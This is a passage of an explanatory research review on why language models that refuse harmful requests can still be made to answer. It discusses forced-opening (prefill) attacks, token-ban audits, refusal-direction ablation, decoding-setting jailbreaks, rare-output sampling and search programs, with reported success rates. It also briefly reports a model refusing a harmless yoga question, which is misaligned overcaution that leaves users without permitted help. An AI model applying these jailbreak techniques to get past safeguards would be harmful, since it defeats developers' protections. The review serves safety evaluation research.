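Kamijo and colleagues propose using their method to audit refusals. A tester would ban refusal words and see what the model writes instead. If the model immediately produces content that violates its developer's policy, they would call the safety training superficial. If it finds another way to decline or explains the policy, they would call the training robust. They do not report running this test, and no one else appears to have published results from it.

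In the closest experiment, Dam, Knochelmann and colleagues (2025) banned formatting tokens instead of apologies. In *Derailing Non-Answers via Logit Suppression at Output Subspace Boundaries*, they put politically censored questions to smaller models based on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. The ban produced more real answers, but also more empty ones and, in some cases, more refusals or evasions.

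The audit would need a different mask from the one in the mathematics test. Kamijo and colleagues identify the start of a word by a marker that the first token of a response may lack, and many refusals begin at the first token.

The results would also be hard to interpret, because a new refusal might mean only that the list of banned words was too short. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that 72 percent of GPT-4o's 144 refusals that gave no reason were identical, while newer models refuse in more varied wording and explain why. That variety would help a newer model pass the audit even if its safety training went no deeper. The mask also changes only the output scores. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) traces refusal to a pattern in the model's internal activity, and that pattern could still steer the response toward a refusal in other words.

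A harmful response would be easier to interpret as a sign of shallow safety training, but its content could still be false, as the insider trading example shows. A garbled response would be the hardest to interpret. The tester could apply the same ban to harmless questions whose answers need the banned words, such as which medicines a person cannot take together, and count how many answers that were correct without the ban are still correct with it. If the ban ruins half of them, a garbled response to a dangerous question is weak evidence of what the model knows.

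## Why does a model keep answering once it has begun?

In the interrogation experiments, a single forced start was often enough for a model to complete a harmful response by itself. Zhang and colleagues at Purdue built their method on models' tendency to continue once they have begun to respond to a harmful request. There are two main explanations. Refusal training may change little beyond the first few words of a response, so that the model continues any other beginning much as it would have without the training. Alternatively, the model may refuse because of an internal signal that it computes from the request before it writes anything. That signal could persist after a forced opening and make the model refuse at any later point.

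### Training that reaches only the first words

The probability of a whole response is a product. If h₁ is its first token, then

P(response | request) = P(h₁ | request) × P(rest | request, h₁)

Suppose that before refusal training, the Lisbon model began its response with "The" 60 percent of the time, and 90 percent of those responses went on to name the city. It would then give the full answer 54 percent of the time. If training cuts the first figure to 1.2 percent, as in the earlier table, and leaves the second unchanged, the model gives the full answer only about 1 percent of the time. It seems to refuse reliably, but if a user supplies "The", it still names the city 90 percent of the time.

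Qi, Panda and colleagues argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024, final version 2025) that current refusal training mostly lowers the first factor, a result they call shallow safety alignment. They compared the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with their base models on 330 harmful instructions. GPT-4 rated each response for harm from one to five, and only a five counted as harmful.

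The two chat models began about 96 percent of their responses to these instructions with one or two stock refusal phrases. Qi and colleagues made the base models, which had no refusal training, begin with such a phrase. Depending on the phrase, the share of harmful responses fell from 69 percent to between 2 and 16 percent for Llama 2, and from 85 percent to between 1 and 14 percent for Gemma. The base models had presumably learned in pretraining that, in ordinary writing, people who decline to do something rarely go on to do it. Refusal training can therefore make a model look safe by teaching it only to begin its responses with a refusal.

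To see whether it had done so, the team went through harmful answers written by another model and compared the chat and base models at every token. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

D = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

pᵢ is the chat model's probability for token i and qᵢ is the base model's. D is zero when the two models give every token the same probability. For both Llama 2 and Gemma, D was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones.

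This result is weaker evidence than it seems. Later words in any text depend heavily on the words before them, so two models tend to agree on them whatever their training. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* found that the difference between models also fades in responses to requests unrelated to safety.

Qi and colleagues tested this more directly by giving Llama 2's chat version the opening tokens of a harmful answer and letting it continue. Without them, the model almost never gave a harmful response. It did so 42 percent of the time with 5 forced tokens, 52 percent with 10, 56 percent with 20 and 57 percent with 40.

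Most of the effect came from the first five tokens, as the shallow account predicts. The rate then levelled off, and even after 40 tokens of a harmful answer, 43 percent of the model's responses did not get the top harmfulness rating of five. Some of these may still have been harmful. The base model's responses got the top rating only 69 percent of the time, even though it has no refusal training, so refusal training may account for less of the shortfall than the 43 percent suggests.

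The team also trained the chat model further on 100 harmful examples. After six updates to its weights, harmful responses rose from 1.5 to 88 percent, and the probabilities of the earliest tokens had changed the most. They then repeated the experiment with a penalty on changing the model's predictions, strong for the first five tokens and weak for the rest. Harmful responses ended at 4.6 percent, compared with 89 percent without the penalty. For Gemma, the figures were 1.9 and 82 percent. Mainly protecting the first five tokens preserved most refusals, which is good evidence that refusals depend on those tokens. The experiment doesn't show what the model would do if a user skipped them.

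Qi and colleagues also explain why training would stop at the opening words. The people who write example responses don't start to help with a crime and then refuse halfway through. Reinforcement learning, in which the model is rewarded for its own responses, has a similar gap. Once the model nearly always begins with an apology, it almost never produces a harmful beginning that could be penalised. The team also trained a model to return to refusing after a harmful beginning, so the weakness isn't inherent.

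Other researchers have adopted this account. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) points out that defenders, like attackers, can exploit shallow training, and cites two defences that protect only the first two or the first five tokens of a response. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes current models as differing from their base models almost exclusively at the first few tokens, citing Qi and colleagues, who measured models that are now more than two years old. It also describes a model trained to write a short assessment and a decision before it responds. The effect of that training peaked around the decision instead of at the first word, so the depth of refusal depends on what the training examples look like.

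### A signal computed from the request

Before a model can choose an apology as its first word, something in its network must distinguish a harmful request from a harmless one. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* looked for this difference in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. A network represents each token as a long list of numbers, and a direction is a particular pattern across that list. The researchers measured the network's internal activity after the end of the request and before the first word of the response, then subtracted the average for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones.

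"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" identifies one direction that controlled refusal in every model tested. Removing it largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

The direction therefore exists before the model writes anything, and it affects what the model does. But the researchers removed it at every position in both the request and the response, so the experiment does not show whether refusal is determined once, before the first word, or again at each new word.

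The system prompt, a set of standing instructions that developers often place before the conversation, can also affect whether a model answers a harmful request. With the direction removed, Llama 2 7B gave harmful responses to 23 percent of 159 test requests when Meta's default system prompt was in place, and to 80 percent without it. Qwen 7B did so for 79 percent with its system prompt and 75 percent without it. Llama 2's prompt contains explicit safety guidelines and Qwen's is minimal, though the researchers' further analysis suggests that the wording alone does not explain the difference.

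### Do model families differ?

In *The Geometry of Refusal*, Ratnakar and Vats (2026) claim that the signal forms at different depths in different models. They compared models' internal activity on harmful and safe requests, layer by layer. In Llama 3.1, the activity was nearly identical for both kinds of request through 95 percent of the layers and diverged only at the end. In Qwen2.5, it diverged about 40 percent of the way through. Ratnakar and Vats attribute the difference to architecture in the abstract, but in the main text they write that training probably contributes too and leave the cause open.

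Ratnakar and Vats tested how firmly refusal was built into the models by shifting their output scores away from it. At the strongest shift, Qwen2.5 7B gave harmful responses to 69 percent of requests and the Llama models to more than 96 percent, which fits the idea that refusal is more firmly built into Qwen. But on a different set of requests, a milder shift succeeded 90 percent of the time with Qwen and 95 percent with Llama, so the difference may depend on the requests.

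They also report that their method drew harmful responses from Llama 2 in 73 percent of cases, against 23 percent for removing the refusal direction, and they take this as a sign that Llama decides late. But the 23 percent was measured with Meta's system prompt, and removing the direction worked 80 percent of the time without it. Their own method supplies different system prompts, so the gap may come from the prompts and be little evidence about depth.

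Two other studies of the same versions of Llama and Qwen don't fit the claim well. *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2026) measured how much each layer contributes to the preference for a refusal word as the first token. In all five models tested, most of it came from roughly the last 30 percent of layers. For Qwen2.5 7B, these were layers 22 to 26 of 28. This could still fit an early separation, because a network might distinguish harmful requests midway and only use that distinction to choose words near the end.

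The results in *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) are harder to reconcile with it. The researchers computed a refusal direction halfway through each network and compared its strength with the output scores as the model wrote. In Llama 3.1, the two were strongly correlated (an absolute value of 0.7 or more) under all three kinds of jailbreak tested, which would be surprising if Llama's middle layers did not distinguish harmful requests from safe ones. In Qwen2.5, where the signal supposedly appears early, the correlation had the wrong sign under two of the three. Park and colleagues attribute the Qwen result to their fixed list of English words. There is good evidence that a signal exists before the first word, but how deep in the network it appears in each model family is unsettled.

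### The score gap at the first token

Li and colleagues at the security company Palo Alto Networks also measure the model's first choice by taking the highest logit among words typical of refusing and subtracting the highest logit among words typical of complying. A positive gap favours refusal. In the Lisbon model, the gap between "I" and "The" is 4.0, which makes "I" about 55 times as probable.

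They measured the average gap on 50 harmful requests for three models, before and after the training that turned them into chatbots.

| Model | Gap in the base model | Gap in the chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6 | 13.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.8 | 15.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.6 | 9.0 |

For Mistral, a gap of 2.6 means the leading refusal word is about 13 times as probable as the leading compliance word, and a gap of 9.0 means it is about 8,000 times as probable. The base models already slightly favoured refusal, but nearly all of the gap came from later training. This agrees with Qi and colleagues' claim that training acts strongly on the first token. The gap does not measure effects on later tokens, so training may affect those too.

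The gap predicts refusal fairly well. Li and colleagues report a pooled ROC-AUC of 0.84 over 100 harmful requests put to each of four models. ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen refused request has a larger gap than a randomly chosen request that was not refused, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In the pooled data, models never refused when the gap was negative and refused 94 percent of the time when it was above 20. The ROC-AUC for individual models ranged from 0.66, too low to be much use, to 0.98.

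The team then altered the spelling of harmful requests to turn the gap negative, and succeeded for 80 to 100 percent of the requests that each model had leaned towards refusing. Of 167 responses whose first-token decision flipped this way, only 48 percent were harmful, with a range of 29 to 65 percent across models. If the first token alone determined whether a response was harmful, the share should have been much closer to 100 percent.

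Li and colleagues conclude that the first token triggers a safety system with several layers. This is plausible, but some of the other 52 percent of responses may be harmless because the model misread the altered request, not because it refused late. In a separate test, the models correctly completed only 30 to 60 percent of harm-related words that had been broken up. The gap also covers only words on the two lists, and a response can begin with a word on neither. Harmful-response rates elsewhere in the study varied by up to 18 points depending on the judge. The 48 percent is reasonable evidence that something after the first token matters, but a poor measure of how much it matters.

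### Turning back partway through

Zhang and colleagues recorded where their program had to intervene, which shows resistance later in a response more directly. The program intervened at the first token far more often than at any other position. Later interventions were spread fairly evenly, and the models generated an average of 74 to 90 tokens between interventions.

Interventions peak at the first token partly because the models initially refused these questions, so the program had to intervene there. But if only one of the average 2.8 interventions per question forced the opening, about two thirds came later. Shallow training explains why the models kept answering for so long between interventions, but not why they returned to refusing.

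Some of the later interventions may not have been responses to refusals, because the program also intervened when a response drifted into harmless material. But the team also saw models break off in the middle of harmful responses under GCG, which forces no tokens during the response. Responses changed course only once, from harmful to harmless text. A refusal that starts late therefore seems to sustain itself, like the refusals that Qi and colleagues started for their base models.

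At every token of each response, Park and colleagues compared the average score of words typical of complying with that of words typical of refusing. They tested four open models with three kinds of jailbreak, using 60 harmful requests for each pairing. Of the 720 responses, 40 percent were harmful. The table shows how well different parts of this token-by-token record predicted whether the jailbreak would succeed.

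| What the prediction uses | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Balance before the first token | 0.68 |
| Average balance over the first three tokens | 0.72 |
| Average balance over the first five tokens | 0.77 |
| Average balance over the whole response | 0.76 |
| How soon refusal words first took the lead | 0.78 |

The first five tokens predict the outcome better than the state before the first token does, and the rest of the response adds nothing to the average. This suggests that the outcome is settled over several words instead of one. None of these predictions is very accurate, though, and a simple search for refusal keywords reached 0.75. For one pairing, Qwen2.5 under GCG, the balance predicted the outcome hardly better than guessing.

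In 40 percent of the failed jailbreaks, but only 8 percent of the successful ones, the scores leaned towards complying before the first token but towards refusing over the response as a whole. So a model can start out inclined to answer and still refuse. Most of the failed attempts that reversed did so early, however. In one pair of examples from Mistral, refusal words began to outscore compliance words at the 5th token of a failed attempt, but only at the 42nd token of a successful one, too late to change the outcome. Much of the resistance in this study therefore occurs within the few tokens that Qi and colleagues describe, and the study provides less evidence about models that break off after 80 tokens.

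A further result from Llama connects the two explanations: the balance of output scores tended to change one token before the strength of the refusal direction did. Park and colleagues suggest that this is feedback, because each token the model writes alters its internal activity at the next step. If so, a forced opening would both skip the apology and weaken the signal that would have produced it. This is a correlation in one model, and the researchers say their method does not identify causes.

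A request's purpose should also become more obvious as a harmful answer grows. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that harmful and harmless responses become easier to tell apart in the model's internal activity the further a response runs. The difference was clearest when the researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the unfinished response and read the activity there. The last word of the response gave a much weaker signal. A model may therefore have better evidence of harm late in a response than at the start, but little training in using it to refuse mid-sentence.

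The source of the late refusals is less clear. Zhang and colleagues think that safety training teaches models to correct themselves as they write, whereas Qi and colleagues say such training contains almost no examples of this. Pretraining is another possible source, since people often write a warning after risky advice. Removing the refusal direction only after a forced opening would help to decide between these explanations. If the model then no longer refused partway through, its late refusals would depend on the same signal as its early ones. If it still refused, the late refusals would have some other cause, and a tester who had disabled the signal could still mistake one for missing knowledge.

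## How unlikely is the hidden answer?

According to Zhang and colleagues at Purdue, the harmful response is hidden deep in the scores of a model that refuses. How deep it is depends on whether we measure the rank of a forced token, its probability, or the probability of the whole response. The same answer can look well hidden by one measure and barely hidden by another.

### Ranks in the interrogation study

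For each successful answer, the team recorded the lowest rank among the tokens the program had forced. The average ranged from 246 for Llama 2 70B to 324 for Yi-34B. The rank varied a lot by question and model. For the request to persuade people to feed chocolate to dogs, it was 51 in Llama 2 70B and 407 in Vicuna. Most of the chosen continuations began with one of the top 500 tokens. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that harmful content still ranks relatively high.

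These ranks partly reflect how far the program searched. Zhang and colleagues say it compared the top 1,000 candidates, but it seems to have searched only the top 500 for the four models in the Llama line, in which case it could not have found lower-ranked tokens. They list 198 successful answers for those models. Of these, 24 have a lowest-ranked token between 450 and 499, and none has one beyond 499, which is the 500th token because they count from zero. The five ranks above 499, up to 980, all come from Yi.

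The program also picked the sentence that looked most like an answer, even if a higher-ranked token led to one that was nearly as good. If it had chosen three times at random from 500 candidates, the lowest rank would have averaged about 375, which is not far above the reported figures. The version with a word filter, which presumably took the first sentence that passed, had an average lowest rank of only 8 in its 14 successes. However, a search limited to the top five tokens got harmful responses from Llama 2 70B on 4 of the 50 questions, compared with 47 for the full search. Most answers therefore needed a token from further down the ranking, though probably not as far down as 246.

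### From rank to probability

A token's rank sets an upper limit on its probability. A token at rank 300 has 299 tokens above it that are at least as probable, and all the probabilities add up to one, so its probability is at most 1 in 300, a surprisal of at least 8.2 bits. Rank sets no useful lower limit. At the start of a story, where hundreds of words would fit, the token at rank 300 might have a probability of 1 in 2,000, but where a model is about to refuse, the token at that rank might have a probability of 1 in a billion.

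A high-ranked token can also have a tiny probability. Li and colleagues found that in Qwen2.5 7B, the leading refusal word scored on average 13.6 points above the leading compliance word. A gap of that size makes the compliance word about 800,000 times less probable, even if it ranks second.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the absolute ranks are hard to interpret and use them mainly to compare questions within one model. They do not report token probabilities, so their results don't show how often these models would have given these answers without interference.

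The Lisbon model shows how the calculation would work. Suppose further training has cut the probability that it begins with "The" to 0.002, while 90 percent of the responses beginning this way still name the city. Ignoring other ways of answering, the probability of an answer is

0.002 × 0.9 = 0.0018

or about one in 556 responses. Forcing "The" raises this to 90 percent, which is 500 times as often, and the size of the increase depends only on the forced token, which carries about 9 bits of surprisal.

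A tester who samples 100 responses has an 84 percent chance of seeing only refusals. The tester would need about 1,660 samples for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one answer.

### One sentence or any answer

The 0.0018 is the combined probability of every response that begins with "The" and names Lisbon. The probability of one exact response is much lower and falls with length. If a model gives each token a probability of 80 percent, a particular 200-token response has a probability of about 4 in 10²⁰, even though every token in it is likely.

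Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, therefore measured three probabilities when they tested how readily Anthropic's Claude models would give information about 19 dangerous substances. For the Lisbon model, these would be the probability of the exact sentence "The capital of Portugal is Lisbon", the probability of "Lisbon" once the model has written "The capital of Portugal is", and the share of sampled responses that contain "Lisbon" anywhere.

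Measuring the probability of one exact sentence takes little compute but misses every other wording of the answer. The key word usually has a higher probability after a fixed beginning, but an attacker can exploit this only by supplying that beginning. Sampling comes closest to what a user would see, but it takes a lot of compute, and a search for the key word would also count refusals such as "I can't say whether it is Lisbon". The probability of the key word after a fixed beginning is the most useful measure for judging knowledge, because it mostly leaves out how unlikely the model is to start answering. Sampling is more relevant to a developer who wants to know how often the model will reveal the answer.

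### Asking 10,000 times

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how often models give harmful answers without any forcing. They asked five open models 313 harmful questions, with no jailbreak. For each question, they generated one response with greedy decoding and 10,000 samples at a temperature of 1, and a judge model scored each response for harm.

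| Model | Questions with a harmful greedy response | Questions with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With so many samples, a judge that wrongly flagged only one refusal in 10,000 would still flag at least one response to 63 percent of the questions. But the judge flagged responses to only 17.9 percent of Olmo's questions, so its error rate on Olmo's refusals is probably at most about one in 50,000. Unless it errs more often on the other models' refusals, mistakes could account for only about 18 of the 74 points for Llama 3.1 8B, so most of the increase is probably real.

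The remaining questions may have no harmful answer or only a rarer one. If a tester sees no harmful answer in 10,000 samples, the probability of one could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Sampling breaks down for much rarer events. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that the sample average is then almost always zero, so it cannot separate a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

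Angell and colleagues get around this with importance sampling, which amounts to forcing an answer and then correcting for the force. They weaken the model's refusals by shifting its internal activity along the refusal direction, sample from this altered model, and give each harmful response a weight:

estimate = average of [p(response) / q(response)] × [1 if harmful, 0 if not]

Here p is the probability under the original model and q is the probability under the altered one. Suppose the altered Lisbon model begins with "The" half the time and otherwise continues as before. In 1,000 samples, it names the city about 450 times. Each of these answers counts for 0.002 / 0.5 = 0.004, so the total is 1.8. Dividing by the 1,000 samples gives 0.0018, the same as the direct calculation. The tester sees about 450 answers instead of the one or two that 1,000 ordinary samples would produce.

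In their tests, the method matched the results of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It needs access to the model's weights and can find only answers that the altered model gives.

The team also had another model paraphrase 309 of the questions, 25 times each, without trying to get around the refusal. The estimated probability of a harmful response often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one question to Phi-4, it rose from about 5 in a trillion for the original wording to 1.5 in a thousand for the paraphrase with the highest estimate. The first number is too small to trust in detail, and picking the highest of 25 exaggerates the change. But the model's weights, and so whatever it knew about the subject, stayed the same throughout. The probability of an answer is therefore a poor measure of how much a model knows about a question it refuses.

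### Rare answers and many users

An answer that appears once in 556 responses would appear about 1,800 times in a million. Jones and colleagues tried to predict such failures from small tests. They estimated the probability of a harmful answer to each request, then used the ten highest probabilities to extrapolate the highest they should expect among many more requests.

When the researchers used 900 requests to predict the worst case among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 86 percent of the time for harmful information. Across all test sizes, the figure was 72 percent. Most of these tests used the exact-sentence or key-word probabilities. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled responses and looked for the key word anywhere in them, and the forecasts were still fairly accurate.

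The method assumes that future requests resemble the test requests. An attacker who adapts would break that assumption, and the paraphrase results show how much wording can matter. No deployment in the experiments was more than a thousand times the size of the test set. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹ by breaking a rare event into a chain of less rare steps and multiplying their probabilities. It also warns that underestimates hide real failures and overestimates waste testers' time.

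### The jailbreak oracle problem

A tester can also ask whether a model has any harmful answer above a given level of likelihood. Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025) call this the jailbreak oracle problem in *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*. They define it for a given model, request, decoding method and judge, where the judge decides whether a response counts as a jailbreak.

A fixed probability would not work as a threshold, because long responses are all improbable. The researchers, at Northeastern University, compare a response with typical ones of the same length instead. A harmful response of n tokens counts if

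P(response) ≥ ε × Lₙ

where Lₙ is the average probability of the first n tokens of responses sampled from the model, and ε sets how much less likely than that the harmful response may be. For a single token, L₁ is the sum of the squared probabilities, because the model writes each token as often as its probability says. In the Lisbon table, where "The" still has 1.2 percent, L₁ is about 0.48. With ε at 0.01 the threshold is 0.0048, so "The" passes and "Lisbon", at 0.0006, does not.

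The team describes its default ε of 10⁻⁴ as covering jailbreaks that may appear once in 10,000 responses, but this does not follow from its definition. If a typical 20-token response has a probability of one in a million, the threshold is 10⁻¹⁰, and a particular response at that level would appear once in ten billion. Harmful responses could be more common as a group, so ε does not determine how often they appear. The definition also compares a response with others to the same request, but the experiments estimated Lₙ from harmless requests. Responses to these presumably vary more than refusals do, which would lower the threshold.

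If the decoder allows ten tokens at each step, there are 10²⁰ possible 20-token responses, too many to check. The team's program, BOA, first samples ten responses. If none is harmful, it searches the tree of possible continuations for up to ten minutes per request, starting with the branches that a scoring model rates as most promising. The table gives the share of 128 harmful requests for which BOA found a jailbreak under each model's normal decoding settings, and the share for which plain sampling found one with the same number of tokens.

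| Model | Plain sampling | BOA |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 91.4% | 95.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.0% | 34.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 24.2% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 14.1% | 21.1% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 14.1% | 16.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.9% | 13.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4.7% | 7.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 3.9% | 7.0% |

If BOA finds a harmful response, anyone who agrees with the judge can confirm it by reading the response. A failure to find one is much weaker evidence. For Llama 3.1 8B, BOA found a jailbreak for 31 requests, ran out of time on 89, and checked everything above the threshold for only the other 8. It had typically explored responses to a depth of about 23 tokens, roughly the length of one of the model's refusals. For Llama 3.1 70B, it finished the search without finding a jailbreak on 58 requests. Even a finished search covers only responses that the decoder allows and that pass the threshold.

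The Purdue program got harmful responses from Llama 2 7B on 45 of 50 questions (90 percent), compared with 7 percent for BOA. The questions and judges differed, so the figures are not directly comparable. But BOA could only use tokens that the normal decoder might have picked, while the Purdue program could use tokens hundreds of places down the list, so much of the gap may come from answers that ordinary decoding could not produce. The 7 percent is also uncertain. In an appendix on the choice of judge, Lin and colleagues report 70 percent for the same model, apparently on fewer requests, and do not explain the difference. They chose the judge that led to the most jailbreaks, a test that a lenient judge would also pass.

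Loosening the threshold raised BOA's success rate on Llama 3.1 8B from 12.5 percent of requests with ε at 1 to 24.2 percent at the default of 10⁻⁴ and 31.3 percent at 10⁻⁸. So for about half of the requests where BOA succeeded at the default, it could also find a harmful response at least as likely as a typical response to a harmless request.

### The effect of sampling settings

Changing the decoding settings can change how often a model refuses. Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation*, which first appeared as a preprint in 2023. By varying only the decoding method, with no special prompt, they raised the attack success rate from 0 to more than 95 percent across 11 open models of the time, including Llama 2 and Vicuna. Trying many settings presumably gave them many attempts at each question, so some of the increase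 may have come from repetition.

Lin and colleagues found a similar effect in Llama 3.1 8B. BOA's discovery rate was 24 percent under the model's normal top-p decoding and above 90 percent under every version of top-k they tried. The Lisbon table suggests why. A top-p decoder with a threshold of 90 percent keeps only "I", "Sorry" and "Unfortunately", which together have 97 percent of the probability, and drops "The". A top-k decoder that keeps five tokens has to include "The", however improbable.

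For 30 of the 128 requests, BOA found no jailbreak under the default settings but found one under every alternative. Lin and colleagues take this as support for Huang and colleagues' idea that developers' safety training overfits to the default settings. The results fit that idea but don't require it, because top-p decoding would cut off an unlikely answer whatever settings the developers had used in training.

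A model that does well in these tests may still contain the knowledge needed to answer. Lin and colleagues also tested a model with latent adversarial training, a defence that disturbs a model's internal activity during training so that it learns to stay safe anyway. BOA found no jailbreaks under the default settings and succeeded on only 3 of the 128 requests under top-k. This is good evidence that the defence made harmful answers much harder to reach, but the search does not show whether the defence removed any knowledge.

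Raising the temperature does not reliably weaken refusals either. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful requests to four open models at four temperatures, five times each. At temperature 0, decoding should always give the same response, but the judge's verdict still changed between runs for 5 to 12 percent of requests, partly because of small differences in hardware arithmetic and errors by the judge. At temperature 1, it changed for 13 to 24 percent.

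Yet the models complied least often at a temperature of 1, in 3 percent of responses. Larsen suggests that high temperatures may produce less coherent text that does not engage with the request. In the Lisbon model, a higher temperature would make "The" more likely as the first token but "Lisbon" less likely at the end of the sentence.

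## Do recent models and hosted services still give way?

No one appears to have repeated the Purdue experiment on models released in 2025 or 2026. Lin and colleagues' search program comes closest, but it considers only tokens that a normal decoder might pick. Most of the recent evidence comes from forcing the opening of a model's reply.

### Fifty open-weight models

In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026), Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine of FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute, tested forced openings on 50 open-weight models from six developers. Their main test set has 179 unambiguously harmful requests, most of them about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each request they prepared 115 openings, made up of five versions each of 23 kinds. Another model, altered so that it no longer refuses, wrote most of the openings.

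One judge model scored each response from 0 to 5 for how much it would help someone do harm, and a second labelled it harmful or harmless. A response counted as a success only if it scored at least 4 and was labelled harmful. The judges received the request and the model's continuation but not the opening, so the opening could not raise the score.

The team calculated two success rates. The best-strategy rate is the share of requests on which the most successful kind of opening worked, in any of its five versions. The any-success rate is the share on which at least one of the 115 openings worked.

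The paper highlights six large models released in 2025. The best-strategy rate was over 90 percent for DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2-Thinking, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B and the Instruct version of Alibaba's Qwen3-Next. The team left out the reasoning that GPT-OSS normally writes before its answer. The rate was 74 percent for GLM-4.7, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and about 32 percent for the Thinking version of Qwen3-Next. The any-success rate approached 100 percent for nearly all the models and was 75 percent for Qwen3-Next Thinking.

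### Success in 115 attempts

Much of the difference between 32 and 75 percent comes from the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance of success per attempt | At least one success in 5 attempts | At least one success in 115 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 11% |
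| 1% | 5% | 69% |
| 2% | 10% | 90% |
| 5% | 23% | 99.7% |

Real attempts are not independent, because some requests are harder than others regardless of the opening. The any-success rate is therefore lower than the formula gives for the average p, but it still rises steeply with the number of attempts. Even without forcing, the version of the Lisbon model that names the city in one of every 556 responses would name it at least once in 115 attempts about 19 percent of the time.

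For this reason, the team also put each request to each model 115 times without a forced opening and scored the responses the same way. DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful response to 83 percent of the requests, so the forced openings can account for only about 17 points of its final rate. Most of the Llama 3 and Llama 4 models also gave many harmful responses without forcing. Kimi-K2-Thinking and Qwen3-Next refused most consistently without it, so most of the increase in their rates is due to the openings.

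The best-strategy rate allows five tries, and the team could identify the best strategy only after seeing the results. The strongest kind of opening across the six models worked on 74 percent of requests on average, also with five tries. Someone with a single attempt would succeed less often than either rate suggests.

Repeated attempts also give the judges more chances to make a mistake, as in the tests that sampled 10,000 responses per question. Struppek and colleagues read some responses by hand and found a few misjudged, but they do not think these affect the overall trends. In the baseline, the judges evidently passed few of the refusals from the most resistant models, which is also somewhat reassuring. But they may be more likely to pass a vague answer than a refusal, and forced openings probably produce more vague answers.

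Larger models were generally no more resistant than smaller ones. In most families the any-success rate was about the same at every size, and among the Qwen3-2507 Thinking models it was higher for the larger ones. This is weak evidence about size, because rates close to 100 percent leave little room for differences. Two models could differ tenfold in how often a single attempt works and still both come close to 100 percent after 115 attempts.

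The team also tested copies of three models whose weights someone had edited to remove their refusals. With five attempts per request and no forced opening, the edited copies gave harmful responses to 78 percent of the requests for Qwen3-Next Thinking, 92 percent for Qwen3-Next Instruct and 98 percent for GPT-OSS 120B. With forced openings, the original Qwen3-Next Thinking had reached 75 percent, only slightly less than its edited copy. Some of the remaining failures may therefore be answers too thin to satisfy both judges rather than refusals. Openings written specifically for this model later did better than 78 percent, so that figure isn't a ceiling.

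Successful forced responses were not always as detailed as those from an edited copy of the model. GPT-5.2 compared pairs of successful responses for clarity, completeness and depth. It rated the forced response higher in 87 percent of pairs for GPT-OSS 120B, but rated the edited copy's response higher in 86 and 92 percent of pairs for the two Qwen3-Next models.

### Openings from outside the model

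In the Purdue experiment, every forced token came from the tested model's own ranking. In the FAR.AI study, another model usually wrote the forced opening, so the opening need not contain any token from the tested model's top thousand, and it may contain details that the tested model then builds on. The study is good evidence that newer open models still refuse far less once an opening is forced, which fits the idea that refusal training acts mainly on the first few words. It does not replicate the Purdue result, because it leaves open whether the newer models' own low-ranked tokens would lead to harmful answers.

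Requiring a particular format can have a similar effect. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) compares open-ended and multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a benchmark that measures knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. It uses a trained version of the logit lens to read the predictions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B layer by layer. When a model had to answer with a letter, the probability of the correct letter jumped in the middle layers, whether or not the model tended to refuse the same question in open-ended form. With open-ended questions, the tendency to refuse built up gradually over the layers.

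The pattern appeared in all three subjects, although the models refused open-ended questions at very different rates in each. This suggests that the format matters more than the subject. The experiment differs from low-ranked forcing, because a letter is the natural reply to a multiple-choice question and leaves no room for an apology. Still, a model that refuses to discuss a subject in sentences may pick the right answer from a list, though the experiment covered only two small models.

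### Reasoning before the answer

Many recent models write out their reasoning before their final answer, with special markers between the two. A user can force the opening tokens of either part, and the model can use its reasoning to reconsider the request before it answers.

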